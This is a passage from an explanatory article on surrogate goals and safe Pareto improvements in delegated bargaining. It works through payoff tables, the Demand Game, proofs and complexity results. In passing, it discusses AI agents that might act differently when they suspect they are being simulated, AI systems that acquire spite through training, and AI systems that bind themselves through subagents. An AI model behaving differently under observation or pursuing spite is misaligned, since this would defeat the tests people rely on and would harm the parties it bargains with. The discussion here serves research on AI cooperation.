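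A threatener could instead simulate the agent, as Baumann proposes, and compare its responses to the two threats. This tests the relevant behaviour directly, but detecting a small difference takes many runs. If the agent yields to one threat 60% of the time and to the other 55% of the time, the threatener would need nearly 800 runs of each for the gap to reach two standard errors. It would also need to know that the copy matches the agent making the real decision, and that the agent doesn't behave differently when it suspects a simulation.

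Verifying that the agent's goals have changed might avoid some of this work. An agent that really minds money being burned as much as it minds the advertisements has no motive to treat the two threats differently, even in untested cases. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists as an open question whether verifying such a change could replace precise checks of how an AI would have bargained in other circumstances.

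It may be hard to establish what an agent's goals are. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines attempts to do this by observing behaviour and by probing a system's internal states, and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. This matters less if the threatener only wants to predict when the agent will concede than if it relies on a verified goal to determine how the agent will act in untested cases.

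Even if Alice knows exactly what goals Bob's agent has, redirecting her threat won't work if Bob can overrule the agent. Bob doesn't mind if Alice burns her money, so he would step in and refuse her demand. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore pairs the change of goals with full delegation to the AI. Alice needs evidence of the delegation, which shows that only the agent's attitude counts, and separate evidence of what that attitude is. The disadvantage for Bob is that he can no longer intervene if his agent gives in too easily.

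Oesterheld and Conitzer describe contracts that pay delegates according to the modified payoffs. Such a contract would give a human delegate a financial reason to treat the surrogate harm as real, even if the delegate doesn't mind money being burned. Alice would still have to rule out a secret side payment from Bob.

### Threats that stay on their original target

Proof that a surrogate goal is genuine has no effect on a threatener who never looks at it. Baumann gives the example of a fistfight, in which your opponent punches you in the face because everyone dislikes it, without having studied you. If you said you would much rather be punched in the face than tapped lightly on the chest, your opponent wouldn't believe you. Baumann concludes that a large part of the population might have to adopt the same surrogate goal before such threateners took it seriously, and suggests this may be one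 reason surrogate goals are rare in practice. A threatener too incompetent to understand the surrogate goal will also make the default threat.

The fistfight also illustrates the last obstacle on Baumann's list. A punch can end your resistance by knocking you unconscious, so for a tap on the chest to be an equal substitute, you would sometimes have to lie down and stop fighting. It is hard to convince anyone that you would. The same problem can arise on the target's side. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the victim of a negative advertising campaign could respond with a positive one, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

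Other threateners understand the surrogate but want to do the harm. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. This includes vengefulness and hostility towards a particular group. Spite makes an agent less averse to conflict. Suppose carrying out the default threat leaves the threatener 100 units worse off and the target 1,000 units worse off, and the threatener values each unit of harm to the target at 0.05. Its net loss is then 50, so it must lose less than 50 from the surrogate threat to prefer it. If it values each unit at 0.1, its net loss from the default threat is zero.

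A threatener that wants to frustrate the agent's preferences might be satisfied by burning money, provided that the agent has a real surrogate goal and isn't just following a policy of responding as if it had one. If the threatener wants to hurt the owner instead, only real harm to the owner will satisfy it.

A surrogate goal can't make the threatener less spiteful, but Macé and colleagues consider whether AI developers could. They suspect that training could produce spite by rewarding an AI for outscoring others, since harming a competitor improves its rank, or by having it imitate vengeful people. Spite could also arise because others give way to an agent that seems willing to accept losses in a fight. They suggest, among other measures, selecting AIs by absolute rather than relative performance. They are not confident that such measures would work on an AI whose goals have already gone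 wrong in other ways.

If the threatener in the example valued each unit of harm at more than 0.1, it would gain by attacking whether or not the target conceded. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that successful coercion requires a believable promise of restraint as well as a believable threat. This threatener would struggle to make that promise believable, so the target would have little reason to concede.

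A surrogate goal cannot redirect harm that someone would rather inflict than not, whether out of spite or for profit. If Alice's advertisements earn her more than they cost, she will run them even if nobody gives in to her demands. To get her to burn money instead, Bob would have to pay her more than the advertisements would bring in, and then he might as well pay her to do nothing.

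## Safe Pareto improvements defined and proved in a worked game

How well a surrogate goal works depends on how well the target can guess the threatener's costs and beliefs. Oesterheld and Conitzer looked for improvements that hold without such estimates. Their main example is the desert dispute between Aliceland and Bobbesia, which they worked out in a 2021 conference paper and a longer 2022 journal version.

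### Principals, delegates and the missing forecast

The two parliaments are principals, meaning they live with the outcome but leave the choice of action to delegates. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that each commission faithfully pursues whatever payoffs its instructions contain, whereas economists who study such arrangements usually worry that the delegate has interests of its own. By default, a parliament tells its commission to play the game as well as it can, but it can also give other instructions, which are public and binding. The commissions then move simultaneously and can't make further commitments or delegate to anyone else.

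If the parliaments could forecast how the commissions would play, they could improve on the default with a lottery over peaceful outcomes, like the coin toss in Chicken. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that they can't or won't. A parliament able to evaluate the game that well would have little reason to appoint a commission. Economists call this kind of ignorance Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risks with known probabilities.

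An improvement therefore has to hold whatever the commissions would have done. Let Γ be the original game, and let Π(Γ) be the outcome that the delegates reach when they play it. Let u(Π(Γ)) list what that outcome is worth to each principal. The principals can replace Γ with a subset game Γˢ, in which the delegates choose from only some of the original actions and may have different payoffs to pursue. By Definition 1 of the paper, Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if

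u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

The inequality must hold for every principal. The SPI is strict if at least one principal also has some chance of doing better.

Both sides of the inequality use the principals' own payoffs, even if the delegates pursue different ones. The inequality must hold with certainty, so a better average is not enough. If a parliament has several rival theories of how the commissions think and no idea how likely each theory is, an SPI must leave the parliament at least as well off under every one.

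### The Demand Game

Oesterheld and Conitzer call the desert dispute the Demand Game. Each country can raise an army or send only its leader, and either way it can demand the desert or yield it. In the table, Aliceland chooses the row and gets the first payoff.

| | Army, demand | Army, yield | Leader, demand | Leader, yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
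| **Army, yield** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Leader, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Leader, yield** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries demand the desert with armies, they go to war and get −3 each. A country that raises an army but yields the desert uses the army only to defend its existing territory. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, which explains the payoffs of 5 and −5.

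Those invasions make it foolish to go without an army. In every column, both of Aliceland's armed actions give it more than either unarmed action. Against an armed Bobbesia, for example, Aliceland always gets −5 without an army and at least −3 with one. The same holds for Bobbesia, so the armed actions strictly dominate the unarmed ones. Removing the unarmed actions leaves the four outcomes in the top left corner, which form a version of Chicken, so neither remaining action dominates the other.

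The parliaments now give their new instructions, each on condition that the other parliament does the same. The commissions may send only leaders, and they must pursue these payoffs:

| | Leader, demand | Leader, yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Leader, yield** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

To the commissions, this is the same game as the one with armies, so they should play it the same way. But a standoff between leaders is worth 1 to each country, and the −3 appears only in the commissions' instructions. The principals' payoffs change as follows.

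| What the commissions do | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs with leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The new instructions change only the outcome that would have been war. Each country gains 4 in that case and nothing otherwise, so its average gain is four times the probability of war. Neither parliament needs to know that probability. Suppose the commissions would have played the equilibrium in which each demands the desert one time in four. War would then have broken out in one game out of 16, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If the commissions would never have gone to war, the instructions change neither country's payoff, and the SPI is not strict.

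Ordering both commissions to yield would also give each country an average of 1, but this order is not safe. If Aliceland's commission would have won the desert, Aliceland would get 1 instead of 2. A parliament that suspects its commission is the tougher one therefore has good reason to refuse.

The argument also doesn't depend on how bad the war is. In the conference version, Oesterheld and Conitzer set the payoff from war at −5 for each country, and the proof works the same way.

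### The two assumptions

The proof relies on two claims about how delegates play.

- **Assumption 1.** If one of a player's actions strictly dominates another, the delegates never play the dominated action, and removing it from the game does not change how they play.
- **Assumption 2.** If two games contain no strictly dominated actions and are isomorphic, then there is an isomorphism between them under which the delegates play both games alike.

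Two games are isomorphic if relabelling the actions turns one into the other, apart from the scale on which each player measures payoffs. Formally, the relabelling Φ must satisfy

u_i(a) = λ_i u′_i(Φ(a)) + c_i

for every player i and every outcome a, where λ_i is a positive number and c_i is any constant. In the Demand Game every λ_i is 1 and every c_i is 0, because the payoffs match exactly.

The proof uses Assumption 1 to remove the four unarmed actions, two for each country. Under this assumption, the commissions would have played the full game just as they would play the part with armies. Under Assumption 2, their play with armies carries over to the game with leaders. The last step compares the principals' payoffs, as in the last table, and requires no assumption about the delegates.

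In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Assumption 1 alone is enough to show that an SPI exists. Cooperating is a dominated action, so the delegates would both defect by default, and joint instructions to cooperate are therefore an SPI. The principals hardly need the new theory here, because they can foresee the default outcome.

Game theorists have rarely questioned the removal of strictly dominated actions, but it depends on the delegates playing only once and making no commitments of their own. Otherwise, they might sensibly cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore rule out further commitments by the delegates.

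Assumption 2 requires delegates to respect only one isomorphism, because some games are isomorphic to themselves in several ways. In Rock–Paper–Scissors, for example, relabelling rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock leaves the game unchanged. If delegates had to respect this relabelling, then whenever they played rock they would also have to play paper in the same game, which is impossible. The principals may not know which isomorphism their delegates follow, but Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if one isomorphism between two games is a Pareto improvement for every outcome, then all the others are too.

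They also show that the assumptions don't contradict each other by describing delegates who satisfy both. Each delegate owns a very long book. Every page describes a game without dominated actions and recommends an action, and no two pages describe isomorphic games. To play a game, a delegate crosses out the dominated actions, finds the page that matches what is left, and translates the recommendation back into the original game. The commissions would turn to the same page whether they played with armies or with leaders. Whether real strategists resemble these delegates is more contentious.

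The assumptions are also too weak to prove some fairly obvious improvements. Suppose Aliceland had a second way to demand the desert by force, with the same payoffs as the first against an armed opponent. Aliceland would then have three actions with an army but only two without one, so the actions could not be matched one to one. To prove the improvement, Oesterheld and Conitzer would also need to assume that the delegates treat duplicate actions as one.

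### Outcome correspondence

To combine such steps into a proof, Oesterheld and Conitzer use a relation they call outcome correspondence. They write Γ ∼_Φ Γ′ if

Π(Γ′) ∈ Φ(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

Here Φ maps each outcome of Γ to a set of outcomes of Γ′. The relation holds if, whenever the delegates would reach outcome a in Γ, their outcome in Γ′ would be in Φ(a). If Φ(a) contains one outcome, the relation predicts the outcome in Γ′ exactly. If Φ(a) contains every outcome of Γ′, it provides no information. If Φ(a) is empty, the delegates never reach a in Γ.

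Correspondences can be reversed and chained. In the Demand Game, Assumption 1 gives a correspondence Φ from the full game to the game with armies. Φ maps each of the four armed outcomes to itself and the other 12 to the empty set. Assumption 2 gives a correspondence Ψ that replaces armies with leaders. Chaining the two yields Γ ∼_Ψ∘Φ Γˢ, which links the original game directly to the new one.

Theorem 3 connects this relation to SPIs. A subset game Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if and only if there is a correspondence Γ ∼_Φ Γˢ that is Pareto-improving, meaning that

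u(aˢ) ≥ u(a) for every outcome a of Γ and every aˢ in Φ(a).

To prove this, first suppose such a correspondence exists. Then whatever the delegates would have done in Γ, their play in Γˢ is an outcome at least as good for everyone, so Γˢ is an SPI. Conversely, suppose Γˢ is an SPI. For each outcome a of Γ, let Φ(a) be the set of all outcomes of Γˢ that are at least as good as a for everyone. If the delegates would have played a in Γ, then by the definition of an SPI their play in Γˢ is in Φ(a), so Φ is the required correspondence.

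The theorem nearly restates the definition, but it shows what someone must supply to establish an SPI. Payoff tables alone are rarely enough, because one must also link how the delegates play one game to how they play the other. The exception is a game in which one outcome is at least as good for everybody as any other, since forcing that outcome is an SPI whatever the delegates would have done.

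Later papers keep this approach but apply it to other kinds of change. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) counts any transformation of the players' programs that guarantees a Pareto improvement as a safe Pareto improvement, whether or not it works by changing payoffs. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check by watching the game, such as a promise not to take certain actions. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) considers someone who picks the game that others will play and may want to favour one of the players.

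### Why neither country sends an army anyway

If Bobbesia unconditionally sent only its leader, Aliceland could raise an army and collect 5, so each parliament's instruction depends on the other's. If each program had to run the other to find out what it does, neither would ever finish. Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this loop by having the programs compare each other's texts instead, a method from Tennenholtz.

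They add one command to the programming language, "play Γˢ", which lets the delegate choose the action without the principal needing to know how it will choose. Programs give this command when they match, and the punishment for a mismatch is the same as in Tennenholtz's construction. By Theorem 1, for any SPI Γˢ, the outcome Π(Γˢ) arises in some program equilibrium, provided that default play gives each player at least their threat point on average.

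Let v_i be player i's threat point, also called the minimax payoff, which is what the player can still secure under punishment. With E for an average, the proof comes down to a chain of inequalities:

payoff from deviating ≤ v_i ≤ E[u_i(Π(Γ))] ≤ E[u_i(Π(Γˢ))].

The first inequality holds because of the punishment, the second is the condition on default play, and the third follows from the definition of an SPI. A player therefore cannot gain by submitting a different program.

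In the Demand Game, each country's threat point is 0. If Bobbesia sends an army and demands the desert, Aliceland's best response is to arm and yield, which gives it 0. Default play in which each side demands a quarter of the time is worth 0.75, so it meets the condition in Theorem 1. Default play that always led to war would be worth −3 and fail the condition. The equilibrium would still hold, since every outcome of the game with leaders gives each country at least 0. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

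Theorem 1 shows only that the SPI is one equilibrium among others. Oesterheld and Conitzer also mention a simpler arrangement, a joint contract that takes effect only once everyone signs it.

Raub's 1990 work on preference adaptation uses changed payoffs for a different purpose. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player tells a delegate to prefer cooperating if and only if the other delegate cooperates. If both players do this, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but a player who does it alone still ends up in mutual defection. The new preferences serve as a conditional commitment. In an SPI, the programs provide the commitment, and the new payoffs keep the delegates bargaining as they would have anyway. Raub also assumes that everyone knows how the game would go by default.

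### When only one side can change its delegate

In the Demand Game, both parliaments have to change their instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer call an SPI unilateral if all players but one keep their original actions and payoffs. The others then don't need to make commitments or even have delegates.

In the simplest example, Player 1 can either steal from a shared resource or refrain, and Player 2 can either control access to it or leave it open. Oesterheld and Conitzer give these payoffs:

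| | Control | Open |
|---|---|---|
| **Steal** | 1, 2 | 5, 1 |
| **Refrain** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

Stealing strictly dominates refraining for Player 1, so Player 2 expects theft and controls access. Player 1 then gets 1 and Player 2 gets 2. If Player 1 visibly commits to refrain, Player 2 leaves access open and both get 4. This is an SPI, but an ordinary promise would achieve the same thing, because neither player has any real uncertainty about what the other will do.

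The Complicated Temptation Game adds that uncertainty. Each player now has a robot, and each robot also chooses between two projects, here called A and B. The robots are more effective if they choose the same project, but Player 1 prefers A and Player 2 prefers B.

| | Control, A | Control, B | Open, A | Open, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steal, A** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| **Steal, B** | 1, 1 | 2, 4 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
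| **Refrain, A** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Refrain, B** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 3, 5 |

Each stealing action strictly dominates both refraining actions. Once the refraining actions are eliminated, controlling access dominates leaving it open. The players still disagree about which project to choose, and the assumptions don't determine the outcome.

Player 1 could commit Robot 1 to refrain, and Player 2 would then have no reason to control access. But this would also change the dispute over projects. If Robot 1 chose B while Robot 2 chose A, Player 1 would get 3. Every other payoff in the new dispute is exactly 1 higher than its counterpart in the old one, so for the two disputes to match, this payoff would have to be 2. Because it is 3 instead, Player 2 might worry that the robots would now settle on A more often.

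Player 1 therefore changes Robot 1's payoffs as well, to the ones it would have had with stealing and control. Robot 2 keeps Player 2's real payoffs. Once Robot 2 drops the option of controlling access, the robots face this game:

| | Open, A | Open, B |
|---|---|---|
| **Refrain, A** | 4, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Refrain, B** | 1, 2 | 2, 5 |

Robot 1's payoffs are the same as in the original dispute, and Robot 2's are all higher by 1. The two disputes are isomorphic, so by Assumption 2 the robots should choose projects just as they would have before. Here are the players' real payoffs:

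| Projects chosen by Robot 1 and Robot 2 | Stealing and control | Refraining and open access |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |
| A and B | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| B and A | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| B and B | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |

Both players gain in every row, although only Player 1 has committed to anything. The robots can still fail to agree on a project, but they lose less when they do.

Surrogate goals have much the same structure. The target changes its own agent's payoffs, the threatener keeps its original payoffs, and a refusal does less damage. CLR describes the work on SPIs as a more rigorous treatment of the idea, and one meant to be more general.

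The proof does not quite carry over to the earlier dispute over an asset, however. In the robot game, Assumption 1 removes tight control because open access is strictly better once Robot 1 refrains. In the dispute, the cheaper surrogate threat is better for the threatener only if the target refuses. If the target yields, both threats bring in the same amount, so the surrogate threat is only weakly dominant. Oesterheld and Conitzer can't simply extend Assumption 1 to weakly dominated actions, because in some games removing them in different orders leaves different single outcomes, which would make the assumption inconsistent. Concluding that the threatener will switch requires a further assumption.

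### Why not simply move first?

If only Player 1 can commit, Player 1 seems to concede more than necessary under the SPI. Player 1 could instead commit Robot 1 to refrain and work on project A. Player 2's best reply would be to leave access open and join in, so Player 1 would always get 5. Under the SPI, Player 1 gets only 3 if the robots settle on B.

Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that moving first is appropriate in many cases, but they doubt that the other side will always make its best reply to a commitment that treats it unfairly. In the Ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects it, both get nothing. Standard theory predicts that the second player will accept even a tiny share, but in experiments people often split the sum equally.

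A player who can't make elaborate commitments might still resist someone who uses a commitment to leave them worse off. They may already have committed to retaliate, or a sense of fairness or a taste for revenge can lead them to resist. They may also want a reputation for resisting coercion. By contrast, a reputation for going along with SPIs is worth having, because SPIs never leave anyone worse off than the default.

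How much this matters depends on how likely retaliation is. Suppose the robots would have settled on each project half the time, so that the SPI is worth 4 on average to Player 1. Moving first is worth 5 if Player 2 goes along with it and 0 if Player 2 retaliates by controlling access, so it beats the SPI only if the chance of retaliation is below 20%. Oesterheld and Conitzer's reply therefore gives a player committing alone a good reason to prefer the SPI only when the opponent is likely enough to retaliate.

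### How hard it is to find one

The Demand Game is small enough to solve by hand. To find out whether a larger game has an SPI, one can first remove the dominated actions, which is quick. One then has to assign each remaining action to an action of the original game, without assigning two of a player's actions to the same one, and check whether every outcome corresponds to one that is at least as good for all the principals. In the Demand Game, each country has two remaining actions to assign to four original ones, which gives 12 possibilities for each country and 144 for both. Only two of the 144 meet the condition. One leaves everything as it was, and the other replaces armies with leaders.

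Checking an assignment is easy, but the number of assignments grows very fast. If each player had 20 actions and 10 were left after the removals, there would be about 4.5 × 10²³ of them. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in Theorem 9 that deciding whether a game has an SPI is NP-complete, even with only two players. A fast method for solving every case would therefore yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The theorem covers only SPIs that follow from Assumptions 1 and 2, and it also holds for strict and unilateral ones.

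The difficulty comes from the matching. Oesterheld and Conitzer show this by translating subgraph isomorphism, a known hard problem, into a question about SPIs. The problem is to decide whether one network of points and arrows fits inside another, so that every arrow in the first lands on an arrow in the second. In their game, an arrow between two points becomes a payoff of 1 and a missing arrow becomes a payoff of 0. An assignment that never lowers a payoff must then send every arrow to an arrow, so a quick way to decide whether the game has an SPI would also be a quick way to decide whether one network fits inside the other.

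NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many games may be much easier. If a game has m actions and l remain after the removals, trying every assignment takes on the order of mˡ steps. This is manageable for a small, fixed l, even when the original game is large. Oesterheld and Conitzer suspect that the problem is harder still when a compact formula describes the game instead of a full payoff table. The problem becomes much easier if the principals can invent new actions for their delegates, because they no longer have to find a suitable match among existing actions.

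## Whether the guarantee rests on sound assumptions

The proof for the desert dispute relies on the commissions handling a contest between leaders exactly as they would have handled one between armies. They may not do so, because they know that a standoff between leaders kills nobody.

### When delegates know the conflict is harmless

The instructions value a standoff at −3, although it is really worth 1 to each country. If Aliceland's commission cares more about its country than about its instructions, it will always demand, because demanding has the higher real payoff whatever Bobbesia does. It gives Aliceland 2 rather than 1 if Bobbesia yields, and 1 rather than 0 if Bobbesia demands. If Bobbesia's commission follows its instructions and demands one time in four, Aliceland averages 1.75 and Bobbesia only 0.25. With armies, each would have averaged 0.75.

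Oesterheld and Conitzer exclude this case by assumption. Paying delegates according to the modified payoffs would make it less likely, at least if they care mostly about their pay.

Removing the danger can also change the value of the other outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that drivers in Chicken earn their friends' admiration by accepting a grave risk. If a crash did no damage, a driver who Dared while the other Swerved might get less than 5. Making crashes harmless would then not be a Pareto improvement, even if both drivers chose as before.

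A more general objection concerns what Schelling called focal points, which are options people expect each other to choose because they stand out for reasons the payoffs don't capture. Suppose custom in the region obliges a younger leader to give way to an older one but doesn't apply to armies, and Aliceland's leader is the younger. Both commissions might then expect Aliceland to yield in the contest between leaders, even if it would have won the desert with an army.

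Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that such context is information beyond the actions and payoffs. If it matters, either the isomorphism assumption doesn't apply or the parties must carry the context over to the new game along with the actions. The paper doesn't model context and assumes that none of it affects play. This assumption keeps the proof valid, but the parliaments still have to judge whether the custom matters, and they can't do that from the payoff tables. A simulated war would probably preserve more of the context than a meeting of leaders, since it can copy the terrain and forces of the real war.

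### Delegates who make their own commitments

The dominance assumption fails in a different way if the delegates can bind themselves. Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each player and mutual defection 1, the principals could also order their delegates to do something worth 1.5 to each. This order is safe if the delegates would otherwise defect. But delegates who can submit programs that read each other might have cooperated, and the order would then leave each principal 0.5 worse off.

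Forbidding further commitments in the new instructions wouldn't solve this, because the guarantee is relative to what the delegates would have done without those instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that delegates make no such commitments, which is reasonable for a commission with a narrow mandate. The assumption is harder to accept for the AI systems that concern the Center on Long-Term Risk, because those systems might commit themselves by deploying subagents bound to instructions that others can audit.

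### Do the assumptions fit together?

Assumptions that look harmless separately can contradict each other. Suppose two versions of Rock–Paper–Scissors give each player the extra option of resigning, which means paying the opponent $10 if the opponent plays rock in the first version or paper in the second. The only relabelling that matches the two versions turns rock into paper, paper into scissors and scissors into rock. If delegates had to respect it, they would play paper in the second version whenever they would play rock in the first. But resigning is strictly dominated, and removing it leaves ordinary Rock–Paper–Scissors in both versions. Delegates must play that game the same way each time, so they would have to play rock in the second version too.

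Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid the contradiction by applying the isomorphism assumption only to games without dominated actions. Their imagined delegates with the long book then satisfy both assumptions. A delegate reaches the same page regardless of the order in which it crosses out strictly dominated actions, and all delegates use the same rule when several relabellings fit. Following their books may still lead both delegates to make a demand, so war remains possible.

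The book would not work with weak dominance. An action weakly dominates another if it is never worse and sometimes better. In this game, the first player chooses the row:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Middle is better than Top and Bottom for the first player. If Top is removed first, Right weakly dominates Left, because the second player gets 1 either way against Middle but does better with Right against Bottom. Removing Left and then Bottom leaves Middle and Right. If Bottom is removed first, the same reasoning leaves Middle and Left. An assumption that allowed these removals would imply that the second delegate certainly plays Right and also certainly plays Left.

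Some stronger versions of the dominance assumption avoid this problem. One of them also removes any action that a random mixture of other actions strictly dominates. Suppose one action pays 3 or 0 depending on what the opponent does, and a second pays 0 where the first pays 3 and 3 where it pays 0. Tossing a coin between them pays 1.5 on average either way, so it strictly dominates an action that always pays 1. Sauerberg and Oesterheld use this version in some of their tests. This version doesn't help with surrogate threats, though, because no mixture of threats can do strictly better when the target yields.

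### Better than the default, but perhaps not best

Even if both assumptions hold, the proof compares the SPI only with the default way of playing. Oesterheld raised this problem himself in the post *A gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. The Center on Long-Term Risk restates it as the question of why parties should choose the improved version of the default instead of a strategy that is neither the default nor an improvement on it.

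In an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, two delegates would settle on payoffs of either (4, 0) or (0, 4). If the two outcomes are equally likely, each principal averages 2. The principals could instead order a joint action that gives each of them 3. No SPI can match this, because it must still give 4 to whichever principal would have received 4, and that is possible only if the other gets 0. Principals who trusted their forecast of equal odds would therefore both prefer to order the joint action, even though it isn't safe.

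One side may also be tempted to move first. Aliceland could publicly order its commission to send an army and demand the desert whatever Bobbesia does. It would then get 2 if Bobbesia backs down and −3 otherwise. This beats an SPI worth 1 on average if Bobbesia is more than 80% likely to back down, so a parliament can't rank the two options without estimating that likelihood.

One of Oesterheld's answers is to split the decision into parts, which he calls decision factorization. In the desert dispute, the parliaments decide whether to send armies or leaders to fight, and how hard to press. However hard they press, sending leaders is at least as good as sending armies, so they can choose leaders without knowing how hard they will press.

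This works only if adopting the SPI doesn't change the rest of the decision. So Oesterheld argues that an agent should adopt a surrogate goal first and decide on other commitments afterwards. His example is someone who will hand their resources to an AI in 20 years. It would be a problem if knowing that surrogate goals would protect them changed many of their decisions in the meantime, including how they train their AI systems.

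In the earlier dispute over an asset worth 300, an owner who expected refusals to be harmless might train the agent never to yield. The threatener's average gain would then fall from 140 to −100, so the surrogate goal would no longer leave both sides at least as well off. Decision factorization therefore gives a good reason to add an SPI to a strategy that will otherwise stay the same, but it doesn't show that a party free to choose both at once should divide its choice this way.

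### Safe for which strategies?

A more general definition makes clear which strategies the guarantee covers. Let p be a profile of programs, one for each party, that together determine what everyone does. A program can be an instruction to a delegate. Let U(p) list the resulting payoffs, and let f be a rule that changes every profile into another. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's definition, f is an SPI on a set P of profiles if

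U(f(p)) ≥ U(p) for every p in P.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* also requires that at least one party gains under at least one profile, so that doing nothing doesn't count as an improvement.

The larger P is, the stronger the guarantee and the fewer rules satisfy it. If P contains only one profile, the parties know exactly what would happen by default, and any Pareto improvement on it is an SPI. Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2022 paper in effect uses a larger set, which contains every profile in which the delegates play the true game in a way that satisfies the two assumptions. The rule gives them a different game without changing how they play. Replacing armies with leaders is an SPI on this set, but not if P also includes commissions that follow the custom about younger leaders.

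Sauerberg and Oesterheld keep the same set but use a different rule. The delegates play a game of announcements, and the rule translates the result into actions in the original dispute. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* allows any set of conditional commitments. It needs no assumptions about how delegates would play a new game because its rule, renegotiation, keeps the original programs and changes only what happens when they clash.

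According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, one way to close Oesterheld's gap is a rule that works for any set of programs. If Aliceland thinks that always demanding the desert is best, it can keep that strategy and apply the rule to it. If there is an 80% chance that Bobbesia backs down, always demanding is worth 1 on average. Replacing the war with a standoff worth 1 would raise that to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, provided that both countries accepted the replacement and Bobbesia backed down as often as before.

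Every strategy then has an improved version, so no default is special. But the rule doesn't determine which strategy Aliceland should improve. An improved version of a poor strategy can still be worse than an unimproved good one, and Aliceland may pick a tougher strategy once it knows that the rule will make the consequences less severe.

### What one can infer from assumptions about play

All these arguments start from claims about how the outcomes of different games are related. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study how to reason from such claims in general. They use a binary constraint structure, which here consists of a collection of games, a finite list of possible outcomes for each, and assumptions about which outcomes of one game are compatible with which outcomes of another. One game is a safe improvement on another if its outcome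 is at least as good under every combination of outcomes that satisfies all the assumptions. "Good" can reflect the interests of all the players, one player or an outsider who chooses the game.

In one example, Alice and Bob can play any of three versions of Chicken. The first has an extra, strictly dominated action. The second removes that action, and the third doubles every payoff in the second and adds 4 to each. By the dominance assumption, Alice and Bob play the first two versions the same way, and by the isomorphism assumption they play the last two the same way. The outcome of the first version therefore determines the outcome of the third.

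A payoff of x becomes 2x + 4, which is higher whenever x is above −4. In the desert dispute with armies, the same change would turn payoffs of −3, 0, 1 and 2 into −2, 4, 6 and 8. Both countries would gain in every outcome, including war. But it would lower a crash payoff of −9 to −14, so it would not be safe for two drivers who risk that payoff.

Chaining assumptions together in this way is quick, and so is intersecting them. If one assumption leaves outcomes A and B possible and another leaves B and C, only B remains. But these steps can miss safe improvements. Suppose games W, X, Y and Z can each end in red, green or blue. W, X and Y always end in three different colours, and Z never ends in the same colour as X or Y. Z must then end in the same colour as W, so if each colour is worth more in Z than in W, Z is a safe improvement. Yet chaining W to Z through X leaves every combination of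 colours possible, and so does chaining them through Y. One has to consider all four games at once to find the improvement.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete. To show that a game is not a safe improvement, it is enough to find one possible combination of outcomes in which it is worse, and such an example is quick to check. Showing that it is a safe improvement may require checking every combination, and 50 games with four outcomes each have about 10³⁰ of them. The problem stays this hard even if the games are small and the assumptions include the two about dominance and isomorphism.

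The difficulty comes from unusual assumptions like the one about colours. Oesterheld and Conitzer concede that nobody could derive the assumptions in their hardness proof from payoffs alone, although focal points might make them plausible. They also identify a condition, max-closedness, under which chaining and intersecting find every safe improvement in a reasonable time. An assumption meets this condition if each game's outcomes can be ranked so that, whenever the assumption allows two pairs of outcomes, it also allows the pair that combines the higher-ranked outcome from each game. The ranking need not reflect anyone's preferences. The dominance and isomorphism assumptions meet the condition. Finding an SPI from them can still be hard when principals design the new game themselves, because there are too many possible games to list.

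Another assumption that satisfies the condition concerns games that are similar but not isomorphic. In one game, two players get 8 each if both choose High and 7 each if both choose Low. If they choose differently, the one who chose High gets 0 and the other gets 4. A second game has slightly different payoffs that make High more attractive to both. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that a player who would choose High in the first game would also choose it in the second, while a player who would choose Low might do either. This assumption seems more realistic than requiring an exact match, but it doesn't make the second game safe, because two players who would both have chosen Low and received 7 each might now choose differently and get 1 and 3.

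## When safe Pareto improvements exist and how often

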